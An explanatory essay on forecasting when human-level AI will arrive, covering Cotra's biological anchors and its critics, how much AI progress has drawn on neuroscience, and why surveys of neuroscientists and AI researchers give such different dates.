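An important input is how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do all of the work than one that can do only the easiest 20%. If this gap is small, growth already under way closes it quickly. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson's central forecast was about three years from AI that can do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. He expected significantly superhuman AI within another year.

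Davidson's model takes the training requirement as a single input that anyone can change, so it doesn't depend on biological anchors. It assumes that companies will keep investing, and Davidson named his failure to model their profit incentives as a significant weakness. Feedback from AI speeding up its own development can't explain why progress since 2020 has outpaced the forecasts, because, as Alexander notes, that feedback had barely begun by early 2026.

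### What went wrong with the 2050 forecast?

Alexander blames the forecast of algorithmic progress. He writes that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computing, but expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual figure was about three times. The arithmetic supports him. Replacing only their algorithmic estimate with Epoch's raises forecast growth from 3.6-fold to 8.3-fold a year, which reaches 10³⁴ FLOP in 2032. Correcting the other estimates as well moves the date only to 2031.

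Cotra had warned that this was the part of her model she had studied least. Her main source was a 2020 paper in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. By 2019 researchers needed 44 times less, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years. She argued that progress would be faster on a narrow, well-defined test than towards transformative AI, because many researchers can work directly on improving a test score.

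The argument was reasonable, but the adjustment was in the wrong direction. According to Alexander, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and is faster on hard tasks because they leave more room for improvement. Even the unadjusted halving time of 16 months would have been too long, since a threefold yearly gain halves the requirement every seven and a half months.

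The threefold figure for algorithmic progress is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues noted in December 2025 that estimates still range widely. If training computation keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, 10³⁴ FLOP would be reached in 2035 with algorithmic gains of 1.5-fold a year, or in 2028 with sixfold gains. It is also unclear whether gains measured on today's models apply equally to the abilities those models still lack.

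Crox found that Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030 when it uses Epoch's numbers. Alexander treats this as a success for the method because 2030 matches current opinion, but the match is weak support. Many people made their forecasts earlier after seeing the same rapid progress that Crox put into the model, so the model and the forecasts would probably agree whether or not the anchors are right. Only the arrival of human-level AI, or its failure to arrive with far more than 10³⁴ FLOP, would test the anchors.

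Alexander also uses recent AI performance to rule out the short-horizon anchor. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take people. AI systems long ago moved past tasks that take seconds, and in May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. But Cotra's horizon describes how a model gets feedback in training, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. Language models learn largely by predicting the next word, a problem with a very short horizon, and they can now complete tasks that take people hours. If anything, this makes the short-horizon anchor more plausible than it seemed in 2020.

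### Objections to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2021 that biological estimates are of very little use for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. He wrote that people who foresee an invention almost never get its date right until about two years beforehand. Some people predicted nuclear weapons, for example, but not that they would arrive in 1945. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant, and compared this to the aeroplane, which nobody could have built in 1900 by spending more on the methods of the time.

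Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy and had used the report in its planning, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism concerned assumptions the report does not make. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out, but valued the anchors for setting limits on the likely dates. Yudkowsky had already argued against this defence, saying that if better methods will predictably arrive before the date a model gives, the forecaster already knows that the date is too late and should move it.

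AI has improved mainly through larger training runs and steadily better algorithms, as Cotra assumed, and no new method has yet made her measure of progress obsolete. But Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late. Karnofsky's limits hold only if computing keeps growing. With the superforecasters' most conservative inputs, Cotra's model gives a 31% chance of affordable TAI by 2100.

Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, objects mainly to that dependence. If computing power per dollar keeps growing exponentially, as it has under Moore's law, it will eventually be enough for any anchor, even one as large as the whole of evolution. On this view, the elaborate biology adds little to the assumption that growth will continue. Alexander answers that every forecast has background assumptions, such as no meteor hitting the Earth first, and that the model is still useful because it turns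 them into a date. The meteor comparison is too generous because a meteor strike is very unlikely, whereas well-informed people disagree widely about future computing prices and budgets, and the tournament showed that this disagreement can move the date by decades.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra spent most of her time on the training requirement, which still spans more than 20 powers of ten, and relatively little on prices, algorithms and spending. Nostalgebraist made the same complaint and briefly singled out algorithmic progress. That brief remark came closer to identifying the report's main error than the argument about Moore's law did.

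The economist David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, mainly criticised Cotra for giving weight to all the anchors. She treats them as rival hypotheses and averages them, so her result keeps some probability at every level from the lifetime anchor to evolution. Alexander replies that the extremes roughly cancel out. The most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, is near the middle, and using it alone barely changes the model's median. But it would narrow the range of likely dates, because the chance of a very early or very late date comes largely from the other anchors.

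In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, later of Apollo Research, argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it treats the halving times for prices and algorithms as fixed, when they are uncertain and change over time. He also expected faster algorithmic progress and thought that transformative AI might need less computation relative to the brain, both of which give earlier dates. His criticism has held up well, since Cotra's forecast, despite its wide range of anchors, gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. In the simple calculation above, uncertainty about growth alone spreads the date for 10³⁴ FLOP from 2030 to 2048.

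## How much has AI progress depended on neuroscience?

If engineers need to know how brains work to build human-level AI, they may have to wait for neuroscience, whose tools improve much more slowly than AI does. Otherwise, human-level AI could arrive decades before anyone emulates a brain.

In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Hassabis, Kumaran and two colleagues argued that brain research has guided AI many times and should do so again. All four worked at DeepMind, the AI company that Hassabis co-founded. *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* covers much of the same history but concludes that the brain inspired AI researchers only loosely and that most ideas went from AI to neuroscience.

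Part of the disagreement is about what counts as neuroscience and what counts as inspiration. Hassabis and colleagues include psychology and the study of behaviour in neuroscience, which makes AI's dependence on it greater. "Inspired by the brain" can mean that engineers took a design from biology that they would otherwise have missed, or only that they took a name from biology for something they would have built anyway.

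### Artificial neurons

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of simplified neurons that could compute logical functions. Each unit adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. A unit with two inputs of strength 1 and a threshold of 2 fires only if both inputs are active. If the threshold is 1, either input is enough. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt added a rule for learning the connection strengths from examples. Today's networks still store what they learn in connection strengths.

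The biology behind this debt was crude. The historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the 1943 framework was "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired. Ideas were also already moving in both directions between neuroscience and computing. According to *Integrating Model Development Across Computational Neuroscience, Cognitive Science and Machine Learning*, McCulloch and Pitts had drawn on Alan Turing's theory of computation. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* recounts that John von Neumann then cited their paper, and nothing else, in the 1945 report that outlined the modern digital computer. AI therefore owes neuroscience the general idea of a network of simple units, but that idea required little knowledge of real neurons.

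### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, grew out of research on the visual cortex of cats. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single cells there and found that each responded to light in one small region of the cat's field of view, called the cell's receptive field. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima designed a layered network based on these findings, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network of this kind to read handwritten digits.

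Suppose a layer has one unit for each pixel of a 100-by-100 image. If every unit connects to every pixel, the layer has 100 million connection strengths to learn. Limiting each unit to a 5-by-5 patch, an idea that came from biology, reduces this to about 250,000. A convolutional layer also makes all the units share the same 25 strengths, so that they detect the same pattern in different places.

The idea of connecting each unit to a small patch of the image came from the visual cortex, but the biology does not support using the same weights for every patch. Hubel and Wiesel reported in 1959 that receptive fields varied in shape and ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. Fukushima and his successors ignored this variation, and doing so made their networks much easier to train.

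Convolution, the patch-by-patch processing that engineers borrowed from neuroscience, helps image classifiers learn from less data, but they can do without it when they have enough. In 2020 Google researchers trained a classifier that did not use convolution. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but matched or beat them when trained on up to 300 million.

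### Experience replay

In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. It stored its most recent million experiences and trained on random samples of them, a method called experience replay. A network that instead learns from each experience in turn tends to overwrite what it learned earlier.

*Learning offline* (Roscow, Chua and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this problem with a network that had learned to classify living things. When researchers trained it on the penguin, which has feathers but swims like a fish, it became worse at classifying other birds. Training it on a mix of the penguin and other birds solved the problem.

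Something similar happens in animals. When a rat rests after running along a track, cells in its hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, fire again in the same order as during the run, usually faster. Rats learn more slowly if experimenters disrupt the bursts of activity in which this replay occurs.

Hassabis and colleagues write that theories of how the brain's memory systems interact "directly inspired" experience replay, but the dates don't support this as an explanation of how replay was invented. *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) introduced replay as one of three ways to speed up learning. The best-known theory that Hassabis and colleagues cite appeared in 1995, partly as an explanation of how brains avoid the forgetting seen in artificial networks. Roscow and colleagues describe the work in AI and in neurophysiology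 as independent.

The claim may still be true of DQN, since Hassabis and Kumaran were among its authors and would know why the team chose replay. If so, neuroscience helped DeepMind pick a promising method from those engineers already had, which is useful but a much smaller contribution than supplying the method.

### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

DQN belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, recalls that his own work on it began in the late 1970s with a project to assess an idea of the physiologist Harry Klopf. Klopf had proposed that each neuron seeks its own version of pleasure and avoids its own version of pain. Barto's first doctoral student, Richard Sutton, went on to develop temporal-difference learning, which improves a prediction by comparing it with a later one:

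V(now) ← V(now) + α × [r + γ × V(next) − V(now)]

V is the predicted future reward, r is the reward just received, γ sets the weight given to later rewards, and α sets the speed of learning. The term in square brackets is the prediction error.

Suppose an animal has learned that a light predicts food worth 10, and an experimenter then rings a bell before the light. With γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the error when the light comes on is 0 + 10 − 0 = 10, so the bell's value rises from 0 to 1, even though food has never directly followed the bell. Animals do learn this way, and Hassabis and colleagues say that research on the effect was closely linked to the development of the method.

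An engineer had come close to the same idea without studying animals. In 1959 Arthur Samuel described a checkers program that adjusted its score for each position toward the scores of positions it expected later in the game. The animal data alone were not enough to produce the algorithm. Sutton and Barto published models of conditioning in 1981 and 1990, based on mostly the same experiments, but only the 1990 model used temporal-difference learning. Between the two, Sutton had developed the method as a general solution to prediction.

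Neuroscience then gained a great deal from the algorithm. Wolfram Schultz had found that dopamine neurons in monkeys fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a signal reliably predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead, and they stopped firing if the juice didn't arrive. For juice worth 10, the formula gives an error of 10 at the signal, 10 − 10 = 0 when the expected juice arrives and 0 − 10 = −10 when it doesn't. In 1997, nine years after Sutton's main paper on the method, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that the neurons' firing matched these errors. Roscow and colleagues write that this theory of dopamine has since explained a wide range of experiments.

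Researchers can also use artificial networks to test theories of the brain. They can remove or alter replay in DQN and measure the effect, whereas in an animal they can usually disrupt it only broadly and briefly. *From generative AI to the brain* (Gros, 2025) proposes that neuroscientists look in the brain for five more ideas from machine learning, including attention and the laws that relate a network's performance to its size.

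### Methods with little biological source

Backpropagation, which trains nearly all large networks, uses calculus to find how much each connection contributed to an error, working backwards from the output layer by layer. Hassabis and colleagues stress that neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were the first to appreciate what the method meant for intelligence. But these researchers did not discover it by observing neurons. Neuroscientists have not established that brains do anything equivalent, partly because the method sends errors back through the same connections that carry signals forward, and most synapses work in one direction.

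The transformer, the design behind most language models since 2017, draws even less on neuroscience. For each word in a text, it calculates how strongly every other word should affect how that word is interpreted. Engineers call this "attention", and Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) say in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* that attention in the brain loosely inspired networks of this kind.

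The Transmitter's essay disputes the resemblance between transformers and the brain. Attention in a brain selects some information according to expectations and goals, whereas a transformer scores every pair of words. It does this by multiplying the activity of some units by that of others, which real neurons could do only awkwardly. A transformer also keeps no running internal state, so at each step it rereads the text so far, with each word labeled by position. Ten years ago, networks with internal loops, which resemble the brain more closely, seemed the best way to process language, but transformers overtook them.

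People can use the word "inspired" loosely, as accounts of dropout show. In this training technique, engineers randomly switch off some of a network's units during training so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them. Hassabis and colleagues trace the idea to the randomness of neurons' firing, while The Transmitter's essay traces it to synapses that fail to transmit. The inventors' 2014 paper cites sexual reproduction, which breaks up combinations of genes, as a motivation.

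### Brain research or more computation?

Hassabis and colleagues argue that very few of the vast number of possible designs for a thinking machine would work, and that the brain is the only proof that any does. They therefore think engineers should study the brain for new ideas and to check existing ones. If neuroscientists find a known algorithm in the brain, as they did with temporal-difference learning, it probably deserves more investment even if it does not yet work well. Hassabis and colleagues want to learn the brain's algorithms rather than copy it cell by cell, as the Blue Brain Project tried to do, and they accept that engineers should use whatever works.

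Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over 70 years of AI research, building human knowledge into programs helped at first but later held back progress. General methods that could use more computation eventually worked better. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat those designed around human understanding of the game. Sutton found the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He recommended building in only the methods by which a machine can discover things, chiefly search and learning.

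In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton objected to programs based on how researchers think they think. That is different from measuring what neurons do, so citing the essay against neuroscience stretches its argument. A learning rule taken from the brain could be the kind of general method he favoured, and his own temporal-difference learning grew partly out of research on animals. He also notes that modern vision networks keep convolution. His examples are all problems on which computation had already succeeded by 2019, so they are weaker evidence about the problems that remain.

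Still, language models have strengthened his case. Zador and colleagues, who include LeCun and Adam Marblestone, expected that matching the perception and movement of animals would be most of the work on general AI, and that human-level intelligence would then be a much smaller step. Evolution went in that order, but engineers have built systems that complete software tasks lasting many hours without first building one that moves through the world as well as a mouse.

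Zador and colleagues concede that exchanges between neuroscience and AI have become far less common, and that AI often uses findings about the brain that are decades old. They call this a missed opportunity. It also means that AI progressed fastest while taking little from new brain research, despite the large amount of data neuroscientists had collected.

### Aeroplanes and birds

Schons's comparison of language models with aeroplanes is a good reason to think engineers need not copy the brain, but a weaker reason to think they can ignore it. Wilbur Wright observed that buzzards regain their balance by twisting their wing tips, and he and his brother built gliders whose wings twisted in a similar way. They borrowed a principle of control from birds without copying their feathers or flapping. Hassabis and colleagues want engineers to use the brain in roughly the same way.

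The comparison with flight also makes intelligence look simpler than it is. Anyone can see whether a machine has left the ground, and the same physics of lift applies to birds and aircraft. Intelligence has no equally clear test and no comparable theory, so engineers can't calculate which features of the brain are essential to it and which are incidental.

An airliner also does only part of what a bird does. It carries more and flies faster, but it can't land on a branch, find its own food or repair itself. Human-level AI has to cover the range of tasks in a survey's definition, and success at some doesn't guarantee success at the rest. The comparison doesn't help predict when emulation will arrive, because emulation would be like reproducing the bird itself. Schons likens current models of the fly to a model of a bird's basic wing flapping in a constant wind.

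### What might still be missing?

The argument that AI lacks something brain-like rests mainly on AI's difficulty with learning from little data, learning continually and controlling a body. Zador and colleagues wrote that a program could beat people at a video game and then fail badly if someone changed the rules or a few pixels. Animals cope better because evolution equips them with skills, or with the ability to acquire them quickly. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* makes a similar argument, citing the brain's flexibility and efficient use of data and energy.

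Recent results on ARC-AGI-3 challenge the claim that AI cannot learn to handle unfamiliar environments without a major borrowing from biology. The test puts an AI system in game-like environments whose rules it must work out by acting, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.50%. In September 2026 the foundation reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

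The result is much weaker evidence about learning from little data overall. Once trained, a model may need only a short session to work out a new game, but its training takes many lifetimes' worth of text. Knowledge inherited from evolution may partly explain why people need less, but it doesn't explain how a child learns a particular language from so few words.

Continual learning is a harder case. Most language models keep the same connection strengths after release, so whatever they work out in one session is lost unless software saves it as text. In 2017 DeepMind researchers tried to prevent forgetting with a method called elastic weight consolidation, based on evidence that learning enlarges some of the spines that carry an animal's synapses and that these spines persist while the animal learns other tasks. The method resists changes to each connection's strength, and resists more strongly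 for connections that mattered more to earlier tasks. It is a clear recent example of AI borrowing from neuroscience, but it has not become a standard part of large language models.

Engineers have relied more on giving models access to notes and records. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that included OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, and 62.7% without that harness. Better handling of a session's record can evidently make up for some weaknesses of memory. Neither score shows whether a model could spend a year in a job, absorb what it learned and keep its earlier skills.

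ARC-AGI-3 also does not test physical skill. Zador and colleagues propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if observers cannot tell its behaviour from the real animal's. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. In 2023 they judged that no system was close to passing. Arbib (2025), in *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)*, likewise urges researchers to study how animals survive, as well as language and reasoning. How much physical skill matters for timelines depends on the definition used, since an AI that can't climb a tree could still do most office work.

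In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported LeCun's view that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. He may be right even if neuroscience has nothing more to offer, because engineers could invent the missing methods themselves.

### Did AI not need neuroscience, or has it not needed it yet?

Past progress can't settle which claim is right, because both predict that AI would get this far. Their predictions differ for the abilities AI still lacks. A useful test would be to pick one of those abilities in advance, such as learning new jobs for a year without forgetting old ones or retraining on all past data.

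If larger models and ordinary engineering produced that ability, this would be strong evidence that AI did not need neuroscience for it. Showing that AI did need neuroscience would require several well-funded laboratories to stall despite large increases in computation, and a mechanism discovered in animals to then solve the problem. Researchers would also need to compare systems with and without the mechanism, using the same data and computation, as they could for convolution once there were image classifiers without it.

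Engineers might also invent a mechanism that neuroscientists later find in the brain. AI progress would then have depended on a brain-like mechanism, but not on neuroscience. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect such a match. A model would have to behave like the animal, and its internal activity would have to resemble the animal's brain activity as closely as another individual's does. Passing would show that the model's design and the brain's had converged, but finding out whether brain research had helped would require knowing how the model was invented.

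The arrival date of human-level AI depends more on whether engineers can find the missing mechanism without neuroscience than on whether that mechanism resembles the brain. If they can, they need not wait for better brain maps or recordings. If the mechanism is too unlikely a design for them to find without measurements from living animals, the date depends partly on how fast neuroscientists can make those measurements.

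## Why do neuroscientists and AI researchers give such different dates?

In two surveys in late 2024, neuroscientists gave a median date of 2125 for the first emulation of a human brain, while AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The forecasts are for different events, and neither survey included both questions, so the 83-year gap doesn't measure how much the two professions disagree.

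### Neuroscientists' dates for emulation

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked for dates in their survey on how brains store memories. Between August and October 2024, they invited 305 people who had published on the physical traces of memory, offering $75 each, and 33 replied, or 12.1% of those with working addresses. They also invited 4,125 people listed in the programmes of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, offering $20 each, and 279 replied, or 7.3%. About a quarter of the 312 did not finish the survey.

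Participants chose the years by which they were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of each species. The table gives the median answers.

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The human date is approximate because participants rounded each answer to the nearest option on a list. The list ran in ten-year steps from 2025 to 2095, then jumped to 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never". Someone whose 50% year was 2112 or 2135 had to choose 2125, so the true median could be anywhere from about 2110 to 2137.

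Kendziorra, who co-wrote the survey, works for the European Biostasis Foundation in Switzerland. Biostasis means preserving people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them, so the foundation has an interest in neuroscientists taking emulation seriously. McKenzie works for Apex Neuroscience in Oregon, and Zeleznikow-Johnston is at Monash University in Melbourne. But their invitation described the survey only as being about the neuroscience of memory, which made it less likely to attract emulation enthusiasts. The median date of 2125 is also later than an advocate would have hoped.

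Emulation specialists can be far more optimistic. Schons expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. Both dates assume that someone first emulates a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's. He describes the estimates as optimistic and says the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. A 50-year delay would move the human date to the late 2090s.

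Schons and the neuroscientists give different dates partly because they mean different things by emulation. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues told participants that an emulation would behave indistinguishably from the particular brain it copied, so it would presumably have that brain's memories. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals and to preserve nobody's personality. In written comments, some survey participants complained that it was unclear what counted as an emulation.

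A much larger survey suggests that many neuroscientists doubt anyone will ever copy a mind. *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience* (Navarro-Peña, Arrondo et al., 2026) analysed answers from 2,657 researchers surveyed in April and May 2025. Only 21.85% agreed that neuroscience will achieve "mental uploading", the transfer of a person's mental activity to a synthetic device. The survey included no question about dates.

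Navarro-Peña and colleagues contrast this result with the 62% from the earlier survey, but the two aren't comparable. The 62% concerns whether an animal could in theory be emulated, given complete data on its brain. Someone could believe that and still doubt that anyone will collect such data from a person, or expect a good digital copy but deny that copying a mind transfers it.

### AI researchers' dates for tasks and jobs

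AI Impacts defines "high-level machine intelligence" as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks researchers when such AI will be feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts it, and tells them to assume that nothing seriously disrupts scientific progress. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the results of the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and after removing people invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses.

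Their combined forecast reached 50% in 2042. When AI Impacts asked about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, the date was 2098. Asking about occupations instead of tasks made the date 56 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the gap at 69 years in the 2023 survey.

The order of these two dates makes little sense. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every job. Full automation of occupations should therefore become feasible no later than full automation of tasks, but the survey puts it decades later. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asked whether respondents to the 2023 survey really expected AI to be better than people at everything and then go largely unused for several generations. According to Portfolio,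 the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and wording contribute.

The two wordings likely make people think of different kinds of work. "Every task" may bring to mind writing, programming and mathematics, while "every occupation" may bring to mind surgeons and plumbers, and the customers and regulators who would have to accept a machine in those jobs. People may still make these associations when told to consider only feasibility. Whatever the cause, the 2042 date comes from one wording of the question, and a different wording produces a date close to the neuroscientists' date for emulation.

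How AI Impacts combines answers also affects the result. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. For the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) averaged the curves. Suppose three researchers put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 at 80%, 55% and 5%. The middle researcher's forecast reaches 50% before 2042, but the average for that year is only 47%, so the averaged forecast reaches 50% after 2042. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues instead took the median of participants' individual years.

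Adamczewski pooled the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This 55-year range summarizes what AI researchers said better than 2042 alone, but pooling the answers doesn't explain why they contradict each other.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), under which AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts on its panel include computer scientists, economists and technologists (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports answers from April and May of that year. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for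 superforecasters.

Leaving out the condition makes these dates sound earlier than they are. If there is an 80% chance that machines match the brain this century, and a 50% chance that, if they do, it happens by 2050, then the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%. It would reach 50% some years later.

Asking experts what panelists will agree on is also different from asking them what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented another of the panel's answers as a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Its *Introducing LEAP* records the later correction that the average expert had predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match. An expert who was certain that progress would be slower could give the same answer if they expected 23% of their colleagues to disagree.

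### One question, six meanings

IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) shows how much forecasters can differ even when asked the same question. The magazine asked a group of technologists and writers when computers would be as capable as the brain. This table gives six of their answers.

| Person | Date | What the answer was about |
|---|---|---|
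| Ray Kurzweil, inventor | By 2029 | Matching people in the areas where they were still better |
| Jürgen Schmidhuber, AI researcher | "Soon" | Cheap devices with the brain's raw computing power |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Credible within a few decades, but very uncertain | Human-level AI |
| Gary Marcus, psychologist | 20 to 50 years | Reading and reasoning about new situations as fluently as people |
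| Robin Hanson, economist | About a century with brain emulation, two to four centuries without | Computers as capable as brains |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | "Well over 100 years" | Machines recognisably as intelligent and as conscious as people |

Brooks rewrote the question before answering it, and his version sets a much higher bar than Kurzweil's. An AI could do every office job without anyone agreeing that it was conscious. But their definitions don't fully explain why their dates differ, because Brooks also thought that a machine as intelligent and conscious as a dog was 50 to 100 years away. He and Kurzweil both spent their careers building machines, so they aren't divided by neuroscience and engineering.

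Contrary to the order the surveys imply, Hanson expected emulation to produce a machine as capable as a brain sooner than ordinary AI research, which he thought might need centuries. Few people who have seen recent language models would still expect emulation to come first, but his answer shows that one person can give a late date for AI and an early date for emulation.

Experts also disagree when a question leaves little room for interpretation. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous math problems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter gave 30%.

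### What each group expects to be slow

Neither 2024 survey gives respondents' reasons for their dates, so their assumptions have to be inferred. One clue is that the neuroscientists' median dates for emulating a mouse brain and a human brain are 60 years apart. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, or roughly ten doublings, so the gap allows about six years per doubling. The cost of mapping a neuron has halved about every five years since 1986, and extending that trend with a fixed budget would give a similar gap.

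Schons leaves only ten to twenty years between the mouse brain and the human brain. If the budget rises from $1 billion to $30 billion and costs grow in proportion to the number of neurons, the cost per neuron would still have to fall 40-fold, halving every two to four years. His date therefore depends on both a larger budget and progress faster than the historical average.

The neuroscientists probably did not calculate their dates this way. Their medians for the worm and the mouse are only 20 years apart, although a mouse has more than 200,000 times as many neurons. They may think the worm is unusually difficult, or that emulating a human raises problems other than scale. For example, researchers can't genetically alter people's neurons and open their skulls to record the cells' activity, as they do with mice.

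Many neuroscientists also think that much of the brain is still a mystery. Navarro-Peña and colleagues asked what share of the brain's anatomy and function science understands, and the median answer was 30%. Only 34.69% agreed that a human being is a set of functions that could run on different physical materials. Scientists who reject that idea wouldn't expect cheaper microscopes to bring a digital mind any closer.

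AI researchers may also think a discovery is missing, but expect it to come soon. The technology site Cybernews polled 103 of them in October 2026, according to the Romanian outlet Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Just over half, 52.4%, said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 18% gave both answers. The poll is too small to support precise conclusions, but it suggests that researchers who think AGI needs a breakthrough don't always expect it to take long.

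### Who answered, and when

Most people invited to these surveys did not reply. The response rate was about 10% for AI Impacts' latest survey, 7.3% and 12.1% for the two groups in the emulation survey, and 1.39% for the survey by Navarro-Peña and colleagues, who wrote to 280,225 addresses. Nobody knows how the people who didn't reply would have answered, though a low response rate doesn't prove that a result is biased.

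AI Impacts recruits people through their publications, so it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues it uses. This could make its dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found that academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than people at the leading laboratories. However, people who make a career of AI may overestimate what the field can achieve, and those at the companies also have money at stake.

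COSYNE attendees are not typical neuroscientists either. Navarro-Peña and colleagues found that computational neuroscientists were more likely than others to think of the brain as a kind of computer, and clinical and molecular researchers less likely. That view should make emulation easier to imagine. If so, the median for all neuroscientists might be even later than 2125, though no survey has tested this.

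Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the AI Impacts survey and links it to effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's survival. The article mainly objects to how the survey asks about human extinction, so its criticism applies less to the questions about dates.

The timing of the surveys explains almost none of the 83-year gap, because AI Impacts ran its survey only two to four months after Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues ran theirs. Timing matters more when comparing either survey with recent opinion. The AI researchers answered nearly two years ago, before most of the progress in AI agents. The neuroscientists answered before the PATHFINDER and LICONN results of 2025, which made brain mapping look much cheaper. Nobody has repeated the emulation survey to find out whether those results changed the neuroscientists'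 minds.

The Cybernews poll used an easier definition of AGI than AI Impacts did, so its results don't necessarily show that AI researchers now expect AGI much sooner. Its definition required a machine to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, whereas the AI Impacts definition requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the Cybernews poll, 22.3% of respondents said that AGI already exists.

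### How much of the gap is real disagreement?

The gap changes greatly depending on which forecasts one compares.

| Forecasts compared | Dates | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscientists on human emulation, AI researchers on every task | 2125 and 2042 | 83 years |
| Neuroscientists on human emulation, AI researchers on every occupation | 2125 and 2098 | 27 years |
| Schons on human emulation, AI researchers on every task | Late 2040s and 2042 | 5 to 7 years |
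| Neuroscientists and Schons, both on human emulation | 2125 and late 2040s | 76 to 78 years |

The last row comes closest to comparing like with like, and its gap is nearly as large as the one in the first row. Brain specialists can therefore disagree with each other about emulation almost as much as neuroscientists and AI researchers appear to disagree about timelines in general. The median date for successful runs of Sandberg's model is 2064, which falls between the two estimates in the last row.

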